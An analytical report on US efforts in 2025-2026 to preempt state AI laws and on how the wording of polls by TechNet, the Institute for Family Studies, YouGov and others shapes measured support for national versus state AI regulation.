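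Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national law that would override state laws on developer liability and create no new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

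On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first bipartisan proposal in this series. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. The preemption was also shorter and narrower. For three years, it would have blocked state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It could still have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

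In July the two representatives introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that deploy AI and set conditions on their own purchases.

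Senators were drafting their own bill, which would override state AI laws and let the federal government stop the release of some models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the end of September the talks were stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

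### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Congress had still passed no law overriding state AI laws, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois remained in place. The federal government's other efforts to override state laws were legally disputed. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November no court had ruled on the FTC's theory or on any challenge by the attorney general's task force.

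Federal pressure may have had some effect on state AI laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to.

Democrats won control of the House in the November elections, starting in January 2027, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers strong federal AI legislation much more likely as a result. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override state laws that protect people less but leave more protective ones in place. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, for example, a federal floor would override California's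 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit, while a federal ceiling would override both.

A federal floor could be difficult to apply. A state might require faster reports than federal law does but cover fewer kinds of incident, and someone would have to decide which law is more protective.

### What the polls asked

Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) came out on 29 May, a week after the House vote. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters nationwide and found that 59% opposed adding a provision to the budget bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media was campaigning against the moratorium at the time and had led 77 organisations in asking Congress to reject it.

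The Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly warned against preemption, says it has run three polls on the subject. In June 2025 it found three people against the moratorium for every one in favour. Its September poll is a poor measure of opinion on preemption, because respondents had to choose whether Congress should prioritise making chatbots safer for children or advancing and subsidising the AI industry, with preemption as an example of the latter. They chose children's safety by nine to one, but a voter who wanted both safer chatbots and a single national standard could have chosen it too.

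YouGov's November poll is much clearer. The Institute for Family Studies asked voters about putting a measure in the defence bill that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Overall, 57% were opposed, 19% were in favour and 24% were unsure. Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14% and Trump voters by 43% to 25%, with 32% of Trump voters unsure.

Only 43% of Trump voters in that poll opposed blocking state AI laws, so the institute's summary is wrong to say that majorities across parties did. They were the largest group of Trump voters, but the other 57% either supported preemption or were unsure. Among all voters, a majority opposed it. The Institute for Family Studies' press release, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), gives no sample size and offers the methodology only on request, so the margin of error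 for Trump voters is unknown.

The institute reversed the question in its larger survey, published in January 2026. Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters thought states should be "free to regulate" how businesses and households use AI.

Demand Progress commissioned a poll to pressure Democratic leaders. The group had recently led a coalition of more than 250 organisations against adding preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November 2025, while Congress was considering that bill. Demand Progress reports that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a bill preempting state AI laws, while 15% of Democrats and 4% of independents wanted them to support one.

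In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the Obernolte-Trahan bill, had Public Policy Polling survey likely voters in the two sponsors' districts. Of those surveyed, 56% in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 63% of the 637 in Trahan's district opposed weakening such laws. The share who opposed weakening chatbot laws was 58% in Obernolte's district and 71% in Trahan's.

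All four sponsors wanted the same outcome. By their own descriptions, none of their questions included the usual argument for preemption, which is that a company operating nationwide shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The table shows which features of a proposal each question mentioned.

| Poll | What people judged | Bill carrying it | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Stopping states from regulating AI | Budget bill | Ten years | 59% opposed |
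| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Forcing states to the sidelines | None | "A full decade" | 81% against |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Prohibiting state AI and tech rules, which could weaken protections for children | None | None | 70% against |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking states from regulating AI | Military spending bill | None | 57% opposed, 19% in favour |
| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | States' freedom to regulate uses of AI | None | None | 62% in favour of it |
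| Demand Progress, November 2025 | What Democratic leaders should do about a preemption bill | None | None | Oppose it: 70% of Democrats, 79% of independents |
| Tech Oversight Project, May 2026 | Weakening laws on catastrophic risk | None | None | 56% and 63% opposed in two districts |

### Objections to using a budget or military bill

James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, began his objections to the moratorium by saying it "is not a budget matter and has no place" in a budget bill. Some voters may have agreed with him but been open to preemption in a separate bill. Others may have opposed preemption in May because they disliked the rest of the budget bill, or in November because they didn't want a fight over AI to delay military spending.

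Toscano and Stone found 62% on the states' side when the question mentioned no such bill, slightly more than the 57% to 59% in the two polls that named one. This makes it unlikely that most opponents were objecting only to the procedure, since opposition should then have fallen sharply without the bill. The comparison is rough, because "free to regulate" sounds more appealing than "block", and a different company conducted that survey with a different sample.

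Common Sense Media also reports that the provision made 52% of voters less likely to support the budget bill and 15% more likely. This finding was useful to a senator deciding whether to keep the provision in the bill, but it doesn't show whether voters would have liked the provision better outside that bill.

Partisan loyalty also affects people's answers when one party is pushing a bill, and it could raise or lower support. Republicans might have opposed the moratorium less strongly because their own leaders wanted it in the budget bill. But their margin against it in May (19 points) was almost the same as Trump voters' margin against preemption in the defence bill (18 points). The two groups overlap heavily, so changing the bill seems to have made little difference to them.

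Demand Progress's questions left out the must-pass bill but were more partisan. One asked whether the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate should "work hard to block Republicans' policy to prevent states from regulating AI". A Democrat could agree because she wants her leaders to fight Republicans on most things. But only 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents agreed, well below the 70% and 79% who wanted the leaders to oppose preemption. Some people apparently opposed preemption but didn't think the leaders should put much effort into blocking it.

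The press release for that poll includes no preemption results for Republicans or for all voters, though it does give Republican results for two broader questions, on tech companies' influence and on whether the government will regulate AI enough. The poll's 70% and 79% therefore can't be compared with the 57% and 59% from the national samples.

### Objections to a ten-year ban

A voter could reasonably accept a short pause in state AI lawmaking but reject a ten-year one, because ten years is a long time in AI policy. ChatGPT was less than three years old when the House passed the moratorium.

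The strongest sign that length matters is that 81% of voters agreed in an Echelon Insights poll that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", while 59% opposed the ten-year provision itself. At least 22% of voters therefore agreed with the statement without opposing the provision. Among Republicans, 78% agreed with the statement and 50% opposed the provision, so at least 28% agreed with the statement without opposing the provision.

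However, the 81% figure doesn't show how many people were reacting to the length, because no version of the statement named a shorter period. The statement was also one-sided. It began by calling advances in AI exciting but risky, described preemption as forcing states to the sidelines, and gave no argument for preemption. Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the figure further.

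The two questions about must-pass bills suggest the opposite. The provision in the budget bill would have lasted ten years, and 59% opposed it. The question about the military bill included no end date, so taken literally it described a permanent block, which should be less popular than a temporary one. But opposition was almost the same, at 57%. Either length didn't matter much to most people, or they didn't notice that the second block had no limit.

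No question in the table covered a three-year block, the length in the Obernolte-Trahan draft. If such a block began in January 2027 and covered Illinois's audit law, developers there could avoid the annual audits due in 2028 and 2029. Opponents might also expect Congress to extend the block. Pollsters could test whether a shorter block increases support by asking separate groups of voters about one, three and ten years.

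### Objections to preemption itself

Some people would want states to keep their power even if the federal ban were brief and proposed in its own bill. The best national estimate of their share is 62%, just short of a two-thirds supermajority. It comes from the Toscano and Stone survey, whose question did not mention a specific bill, duration or danger. Support was roughly the same or stronger in the six states they surveyed separately, so it was not confined to Democratic states. Their experiment with hypothetical candidates also found that Republicans in strongly Republican states could lose support by backing preemption.

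The 62% still doesn't show that voters oppose the bills now in Congress. Toscano and Stone asked about the *use* of AI in businesses and at home, while the June draft would have blocked state laws on its *development*. A voter could want Tennessee to regulate how employers use AI in hiring but accept the federal government setting the safety tests for OpenAI's next model. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could continue to regulate the use of AI in hiring.

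Opposition is higher when a question mentions what people could lose. In the Common Sense Media poll, 70% of voters and 68% of Republicans said Congress should not prohibit states from enacting or enforcing AI and tech rules because this could roll back online protections for children and teenagers. The Republican figure is 18 points higher than Republican opposition to the budget provision. Part of that gap must come from the reason given in the question. Nearly everyone already accepted that reason, as 93% of voters in the same poll were worried about children seeing sexualised AI-generated content. The concern was also plausible, because the moratorium would have covered state laws on chatbots. But the FRONTIER Act expressly spares protections for minors, so the 70% is a weak guide to how people would judge it.

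The Tech Oversight Project's questions come closest to the Obernolte-Trahan bill, since they concerned laws on catastrophic risk, which the June draft could have overridden, but they also have the most slanted description. According to the press release, voters judged their representative's efforts to "weaken" those laws, whereas Obernolte and Trahan would say they were replacing a set of state rules with a national one. Someone who has just heard that a law guards against catastrophe is unlikely to favour weakening it, so 56% is not an especially high figure for Obernolte's district. The interviews also took place two to three weeks before the draft came out, so few voters can have known what was in it.

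Massachusetts had no frontier AI law of its own in May 2026, so the 63% in Trahan's district who opposed weakening "existing laws" on catastrophic risk were either thinking of other states' laws or assuming Massachusetts had one. The seven-point difference between the districts is slightly too large to attribute to chance, and the 13-point difference on chatbot laws is far too large. A Democratic-held district might be expected to show more opposition to loosening any of the rules.

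People disagree about whether the bill would have affected chatbot laws at all. The Tech Oversight Project argues that companies would claim in court that rules on chatbots, children's privacy and discrimination regulate model development. The chatbot results are relevant only if the courts would have agreed, because otherwise the voters in both districts were objecting to something the bill would not have done.

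### Objections to leaving a gap

Steyer also objected that the moratorium left families "to fend for themselves" because it didn't replace state protections with federal ones. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI in the House, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing" (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). He added that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set a federal floor for privacy.

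Even some organised opponents of preemption would accept it if it came with comprehensive federal regulation. Public First Action, a campaign group that has received $20 million from Anthropic, has fought attempts to override state AI laws. But its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. Many voters may feel the same way, and they would be counted as opponents in a poll that mentioned only blocking state laws.

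The questions in the table cannot be used to identify these voters, because none described federal rules that would replace the state ones. Some respondents may have assumed that blocking state laws would leave AI companies with no rules at all, which was true of the moratorium, and others that Congress would write its own. The opposition figures of 57% and 59% combine the answers of both groups.

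In the closest evidence, also from Echelon Insights, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Most people would probably not be satisfied if only the federal government did. At least 14% of voters must have given this answer without opposing the ten-year ban, even though the ban would have stopped the states from regulating AI. They may have been unsure about the ban, or may not have connected the two questions.

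"Both" also fits several quite different laws. Trahan's floor would let California and New York go further than Congress on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government primary authority over audits and incident reports and leave the states to deal with schools, employers and children. Both levels of government would regulate AI under either law, so Congress can't use the 73% figure to choose between them. TechNet's polls and the AI Policy Institute's three-way question, which included a national standard, give a less one-sided picture than the polls that asked only about blocking state laws.

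## Why some polls find support for a single national rule

On 21 November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies reported that 57% of voters opposed using the defence bill to block state AI laws. The next day Morning Consult began a poll for TechNet, the technology trade association, in which 75% of voters preferred a single national AI policy to separate state policies. If both samples represented the electorate, at least 32% of voters held both views (57 plus 75, minus 100).

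TechNet asked whether there should be a national policy, while the Institute for Family Studies asked whether Congress should block state laws, so the different results don't necessarily mean that respondents were confused.

### One policy or fifty

Morning Consult first asked TechNet's question on 3 and 4 June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. It interviewed 2,065 registered voters online and asked them to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The national policy was preferred by 71% and the state policies by 29%, with a margin of error of two points. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) prints every question in order.

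The question doesn't mention states losing any power, so a voter could pick the national policy simply because she wants Congress to write one. Because the moratorium included no federal rules, most voters preferred a national policy that its supporters were not proposing.

TechNet's wording may have made the alternative to a single national rule sound worse than it was. Fifty separate development policies would be hard for any company to follow, but by December 2026 only three states regulated frontier developers, two of them in much the same way. However, TechNet did ask specifically about the *development* of AI, which was the subject of the June 2026 federal draft.

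TechNet's results include no "not sure" answers to this question, although most of the survey's other questions had them. In the question just before it, 63% agreed that a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the world, 16% disagreed and 22% had no opinion. At least 8% of the sample must therefore have chosen the national policy without having agreed with that statement. The states' side gained more, rising from 16% to 29%, so the forced choice didn't clearly favour TechNet's position, but it left unclear how many people had no settled view.

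The question also left out shared authority. Later in the survey, 70% agreed with a statement that national standards would be vital for companies operating in several states and would still leave each state room to deal with local concerns. At least 46% of the sample both agreed with this statement and chose the single national policy at the end. That figure may be too high, because the statement combines two claims and people tend to agree with statements. Even so, TechNet's own survey suggests that many supporters of a national policy don't expect it to end state lawmaking.

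### What the earlier questions did

Near the end of the June survey, Morning Consult told respondents that people sometimes change their minds and asked them to choose again. This time they chose the national policy by 76% to 24%. Between the two choices, they had answered nine questions, including several that mentioned that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and others about whether differing state laws would hold back start-ups or make it harder to compete with China.

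The questions in the middle of TechNet's survey were one-sided, but they raised support by only about four points, or 88 people. Critics who attribute the 76% support to these questions are therefore mostly wrong.

The first choice also came after questions that could have influenced it. People had already been asked which country was leading in AI, how concerned they were that adversaries like China could be winning, and whether they agreed with the statement about a national standard. A clean test would have asked a random half of the sample to choose before answering those questions.

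Morning Consult repeated the survey with 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November, adding another question about foreign rivals before the first choice. It also changed the statement about a national standard to emphasise clear rules for American companies, and agreement rose from 63% to 69%. The first choice still came out at 71% to 29%, and the second at 75% to 25%, so small changes to the introduction evidently didn't matter much. However, both surveys mentioned China first, so they can't show what voters would have said otherwise.

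TechNet (2025) announced the 75% result, with support from 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats. It had used the 76% result in June. The 71% is the better estimate because voters had heard mostly one side's arguments just before they answered the later question. One question did include the view that states should lead because federal regulation is too slow, but respondents were asked only how concerned they were about start-ups.

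The November press release also reports that 68% of voters think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. In the full results, the poll's statement was about *national* security standards and began by suggesting that these authorities may lack the knowledge to find security flaws. Someone who doesn't want Illinois to set national security policy could still want it to require annual audits of OpenAI.

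That survey also tested two wordings of a question. About half the sample read that "individual states" should not control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64% agreed while 17% disagreed. The other half read the same claim about "large states like California or Texas", and 60% agreed while 23% disagreed. Naming the two states seems to have made people slightly more willing to defend state power, perhaps because many respondents live there, although TechNet might have expected resentment of big states to raise agreement.

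The November survey is also poor evidence of public support for acting without Congress. When Morning Consult asked who should decide on AI laws, 49% chose Congress, 17% the president and 14% someone else, while the rest gave no opinion. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws less than three weeks later.

### The same pollsters, with different questions

The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes preemption, also hired Morning Consult. Between 17 and 19 December 2025, Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters whether states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns", or should be prohibited from passing them so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations. The Tech Oversight Project reported that 57% favoured letting states pass AI laws, 24% favoured prohibiting them from doing so, and 18% were not sure.

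Among those who took a side, 70% favoured state laws, almost the reverse of TechNet's poll, in which 71% favoured a national policy. Differences between the samples can't explain this. The same company interviewed both samples online, less than four weeks apart, and their shares of Democrats, Republicans and independents differed by no more than two points.

This question gave a reason for each answer, but the reasons weren't equally appealing, because the case for state laws was about people's local needs and the case against them was about burdens on companies. The question also opened with Trump's executive order, so some Democrats may have answered out of opposition to Trump. And it offered no national policy, so voters who disliked the patchwork of state laws had to accept a ban on those laws with nothing to replace them.

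YouGov, which conducted the Institute for Family Studies poll, separately asked a much plainer question. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025) reports that, of 14,928 adults surveyed on 26 November 2025, 34% were in favour of the federal government blocking state AI laws, 36% were against and 30% were not sure. When YouGov (2026) repeated the question with 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were not sure. Chance could account for much of that change.

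Opposition in the first of these polls was 21 points lower than in the Institute for Family Studies poll, which the same company had conducted days earlier. One poll surveyed adults and the other voters, but the share of unsure people was only six points higher among the adults, too small a difference to explain the gap. The mention of a military spending bill may have mattered a good deal. The 62% that Toscano and Stone found without naming any bill had suggested otherwise, but their phrase "free to regulate" may have attracted support that YouGov's plain wording did not.

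The 57% figure therefore warrants as much caution as the 75% figure. When the question mentions no bill, gives no reasons and offers no alternative, opponents of blocking state laws have at most a modest lead, and nearly a third of adults say they don't know.

YouGov's spring poll also shows that opinion on preemption can't be inferred from opinion on regulation. In the same sample, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, so at least 35% wanted more regulation but didn't oppose blocking state laws. Some of these people were unsure, and others may have thought the federal government would regulate AI better than the states.

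### Questions that allow a middle position

In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, half said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules with no end point, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14% were not sure. Allowing state regulation until Congress acts was the most popular answer in both parties, chosen by 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Only 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

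In its report, the AI Policy Institute adds the first group (50%) to the second and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. That is accurate, but TechNet could just as easily add the same 50% to the last group and say that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once Congress acts.

What those people want after Congress acts is less certain. The question left out what the federal law would contain and whether states would lose all their power over AI when it passed. Some people may have picked the middle answer mainly because they think states should be allowed to act now. The question also had no option for people who want federal and state rules to operate together permanently.

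Demand Progress, which campaigned against preemption, reports in *National AI Toplines* (2025) that 53% of respondents to its November 2025 poll preferred a minimum federal standard that states could add to, 34% preferred a single national standard with no state additions, and 13% were not sure. Republicans leaned towards the single standard, by 46% to 38%, while Democrats preferred the minimum by 61% to 24%.

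This question is the most useful so far for a legislator because it separates two laws that could both be called a "national standard". If TechNet's respondents thought the same way, many of the 71% would have chosen the minimum if it had been an option. But the result has weaknesses. Only 1,529 of the 2,257 likely voters answered, probably because others had left the survey by then. Those who stayed had just answered several questions about Republicans trying to force the policy through in the defence bill, which may have widened the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

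Before the partisan material, respondents in the same survey answered a simpler question about whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, and 52% said yes while 35% said no. Republicans were close to evenly split, at 47% to 41%. The minimum standard got about as much support, so adding a federal law to the question didn't noticeably reduce support for state authority.

Shared authority had even more support in a May 2025 Echelon Insights poll, in which 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, according to Common Sense Media. TechNet conducted its interviews within days of that poll's release. If the two samples were comparable, at least 44% of voters wanted shared regulation but chose a single national policy in TechNet's poll, which didn't offer a shared option. Common Sense Media's announcement doesn't include the question or the other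 answers, so it is hard to know how much they encouraged voters to choose "both".

The strongest independent evidence of support for a national approach comes from an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of a random sample of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. It asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Of those surveyed, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Among people who took a side, 78% chose the federal government, slightly more than in either of TechNet's surveys. TechNet's sponsorship and the questions about China therefore do not fully explain its result.

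A person who wants the federal government to take the lead could want Congress to write the main law and California to add stricter rules for chatbots. The parties differed only modestly, with 57% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans choosing the federal government. Answers differed more by people's experience with AI. In the center's later breakdown, 57% of heavy AI users chose the federal government. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 38% did and 42% were unsure.

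Support for federal oversight looks weaker when a poll lists Congress and the president as separate options. In Balara's December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 voters, 28% said the tech industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Congress and the president together had 35%, nine points more than the states, even though the states beat Congress alone.

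| Poll | What people chose between | National rule, federal lead or a block on states | State authority | Middle position | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025, first choice | One national policy, or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered | Not reported |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | States not allowed, or allowed, to make AI laws | 35% | 52% | Not offered | 12% |
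| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Single standard, or minimum plus state additions | 34% | Not offered alone | 53% | 13% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | Support or oppose blocking state laws | 34% | 36% | Not offered | 30% |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | States prohibited from passing AI laws, or able to | 24% | 57% | Not offered | 18% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Federal or state lead | 52% | 15% | Not offered | 33% |
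| YouGov, spring 2026 | Support or oppose blocking state laws | 31% | 40% | Not offered | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No state rules, state rules, or state rules until Congress acts | 16% | 20% | 50% | 14% |

Support for the national option ranges from 16% to 71% across the polls. It exceeds half only where the option is some kind of federal leadership and the wording doesn't mention stopping the states from regulating AI.

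### How a voter can agree with both sides

Suppose an Illinois voter prefers a strong national standard to her state's own law, and prefers either to having no AI rules. TechNet asked respondents to choose between a national policy and state policies, so she would pick the national one. With the same preferences, she would oppose the moratorium if a pollster asked about it, because she would lose the Illinois law and get no national standard in return.

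If 71% of people prefer a national policy to state policies and 57% prefer state laws to a block with no replacement, then roughly 28% to 57% hold both preferences that make up this ranking. Using the 36% who opposed a block in YouGov's plain question instead of the 57% lowers the minimum to 7%, although many of the unsure people in that poll might also oppose a block if they learned that nothing would replace the state laws.

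The AI Policy Institute's question comes closer to measuring this group directly, since one of its three answers includes the words "until Congress passes federal legislation", which describe the Illinois voter's position well. The answers can also be grouped to produce either side's headline finding. Leaving out respondents who were unsure, 77% would either bar state rules now or allow them only until Congress acts, which is close to TechNet's result. Among the same respondents, 81% would let states regulate for now, the position that opponents of the moratorium were defending.

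So most of the apparent conflict concerns timing, but voters who want a national law still disagree about whether states should be able to go further. A majority favored a federal minimum, which states could exceed, in response to the Demand Progress question, though Republicans leaned the other way. There is little other evidence on this point.

### The case for each side's wording

TechNet can argue that its question describes the decision that matters in the long run. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so a strict rule in one large state can affect customers everywhere. Linda Moore, who runs TechNet, says many of the more than 1,000 bills introduced in 2025 contained overlapping and contradictory requirements. Voters who are asked only about "blocking" states learn what they would lose, but not why anyone would propose blocking them.

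The figure of 1,000 counts bills, and most state bills never become law, as the chatbot bills of 2026 showed. The Carnegie Endowment adds that, in the history of federal regulation, differences between state laws have rarely been enough on their own to justify preemption. The industry must also form a national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier models may well meet that test, but a school's use of AI to grade essays probably doesn't.

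Opponents of preemption can answer that their wording described the proposals before Congress. The moratorium contained no national AI policy, and Republican leaders had published no text for the defence bill when the Institute for Family Studies ran its November poll. Calling either one a "single national policy" would have led voters to expect a federal rule that nobody had written. *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly criticises Trump's executive order for targeting state laws well before a durable federal framework existed.

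Some of these opponents would accept national rules. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), its founder, James Steyer, says that Congress has an important role and can "set the floor", but should not preempt state safety laws. TechNet's question did not offer that position as an answer.

The opponents' wording described the 2025 proposals more accurately. That changed in June 2026, when the Obernolte-Trahan draft included federal rules as well as a block on state laws. A question only about blocking state laws now omits the federal rules in such a bill, and TechNet's question omits the block on state laws.

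### What a fair question would include

Pollsters should first specify what the federal rule would contain. "National policy" could mean independent audits and fines, or a website where companies post their safety plans. Someone willing to give up California's law for audits and fines might refuse to give it up for the website.

Among these polls, only Demand Progress's tried to test whether the content of a federal rule affects support for it. It asked whether blocking state laws would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies. 56% would still let states add rules and 31% would not, so promising transparency didn't persuade many people to support blocking state laws. Republicans, who had preferred a single standard in the previous question, leaned towards letting states add rules, by 44% to 40%. But the answer favouring the states began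 with "Even if Congress passed a minimum standard", which makes it hard to tell whether the federal rule's content or the new phrasing changed their answers. A better test would describe a weak federal law to one random group and a strict one to another, with identical answer options.

The question should also say in plain language whether the federal rule is a minimum or a maximum. People could choose between a federal law that replaces state rules on the same subject, a federal law that states can add to, and state laws alone. They should also be able to answer "not sure" or that neither level of government should regulate AI. It would help to say when the state rules would lapse, because some voters would accept losing them on the day a federal law takes effect but not two years earlier.

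Finally, voters need to know which state laws a bill would override. Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and recent proposals have had exceptions. DLA Piper (2025) notes that Trump's December order told officials not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own purchases of AI. A voter who hears only "state AI laws" may think first of laws on chatbots and children, and oppose a bill that wouldn't affect those laws. To ask New Yorkers fairly about the FRONTIER Act, a pollster would explain that the state could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents but could still protect minors.

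## Support when slower progress, competition with China or higher costs are named

TechNet's surveys mentioned competition with China before asking voters who should regulate AI. Other pollsters have mentioned this competition, or another downside of regulation, in the question itself, asking whether people still want rules.

### Slower development

In its April and May 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup asked about slower progress. Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

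Gallup's question is fairer than most because both answers included a drawback. But "maintain" suggests that the country already had such rules, and in spring 2025 Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models. Some people may have chosen the rules because keeping things as they are sounded safe. Gallup also didn't ask which rules they had in mind.

The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. In the same survey, 81% thought safety should come before the pursuit of innovation, according to Claims Journal.

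Mentioning slower development seems to have made little difference to support. In June, Verasight found 89% support for outside review of powerful models without mentioning any drawback. The comparison is rough because the Hugging Face hack happened between the June and September surveys and may have raised support for rules.

A bigger problem with using the 86% as evidence that people would accept a sacrifice is that most Americans already want AI to develop more slowly. An "even if" clause tests support only if respondents dislike what it describes. In the Quinnipiac survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll thought the pace was too fast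 and 8% thought it was too slow. Many of these people probably saw slower development as a second benefit of the safety standards.

The 23% of Quinnipiac's sample who hadn't asked to stop or slow AI development are the better test of support. Because the other respondents make up only 77%, at least nine points of the 86% who accepted slower development in exchange for safety standards must have come from this group. So roughly four in ten of the group, at minimum, accepted slower development, and the true share could be much higher.

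Support was far lower in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which Bullfinch Group conducted that September. In that survey, 54% of adults preferred more government oversight even if it meant slower AI progress, 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. Among people who took a side, 70% chose oversight, compared with 90% who chose rules in Gallup's survey, so the larger share of unsure people explains only part of the gap.

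The rest probably comes from the wording. A person can want to keep data security rules without wanting "more government oversight". Massachusetts voters gave a similar answer, 59% to 23%, when MassINC Polling Group asked them to choose between government oversight and companies free of "government interference".

In the Demand Progress survey, 76% of adults also said companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release, in answer to a question that mentioned no drawbacks. At least 22% of adults must have supported that requirement but not chosen more oversight if it meant slower progress. Some of them may have been unwilling to accept the delay, and others may not think of proving safety as government oversight.

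In its May survey of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) asked whether AI regulation should prioritise "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or promoting innovation "even if it increases risks to the public". Interviewers pressed anyone who wanted both to pick one. Voters chose protecting public interests by 80% to 19%. Balara reports little difference between the parties, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing this option.

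The second answer was harder to defend because few people would choose to increase risks to the public. But this format doesn't always produce a lopsided result. In the same survey, Fox News asked whether welfare programmes should prioritise preventing fraud, even if some eligible people lost benefits, or protecting those benefits, even if it meant some fraud. Voters preferred protecting benefits by only 56% to 43%. They apparently minded both lost benefits and fraud, and minded slower innovation much less.

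Many people may accept slower progress because they expect little from AI. In Gallup's survey, 30% of those who chose safety rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who chose speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a similar pattern by age in a 2025 Axios Harris poll. In that poll, 77% thought businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, including 91% of baby boomers and 63% of millennials. The poll was about how companies should behave, not what the law should require. If more people come to rely on AI at work, delays will affect them more, and they may be less willing to accept them.

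### Staying ahead of China

In the Quinnipiac survey, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people ranked this against safety. The 81% who put safety before innovation weren't choosing between safety and staying ahead of China, so their answers don't show how they would rank the two.

At least 50% of respondents must have held both views (81 plus 69, minus 100). If exactly 50% did, 31% cared only about safety and 19% only about China. If everyone with both goals chose safety when the two conflicted, safety would win 81% to 19%. If they all chose China, safety would lose 69% to 31%. The published majorities are consistent with both outcomes.

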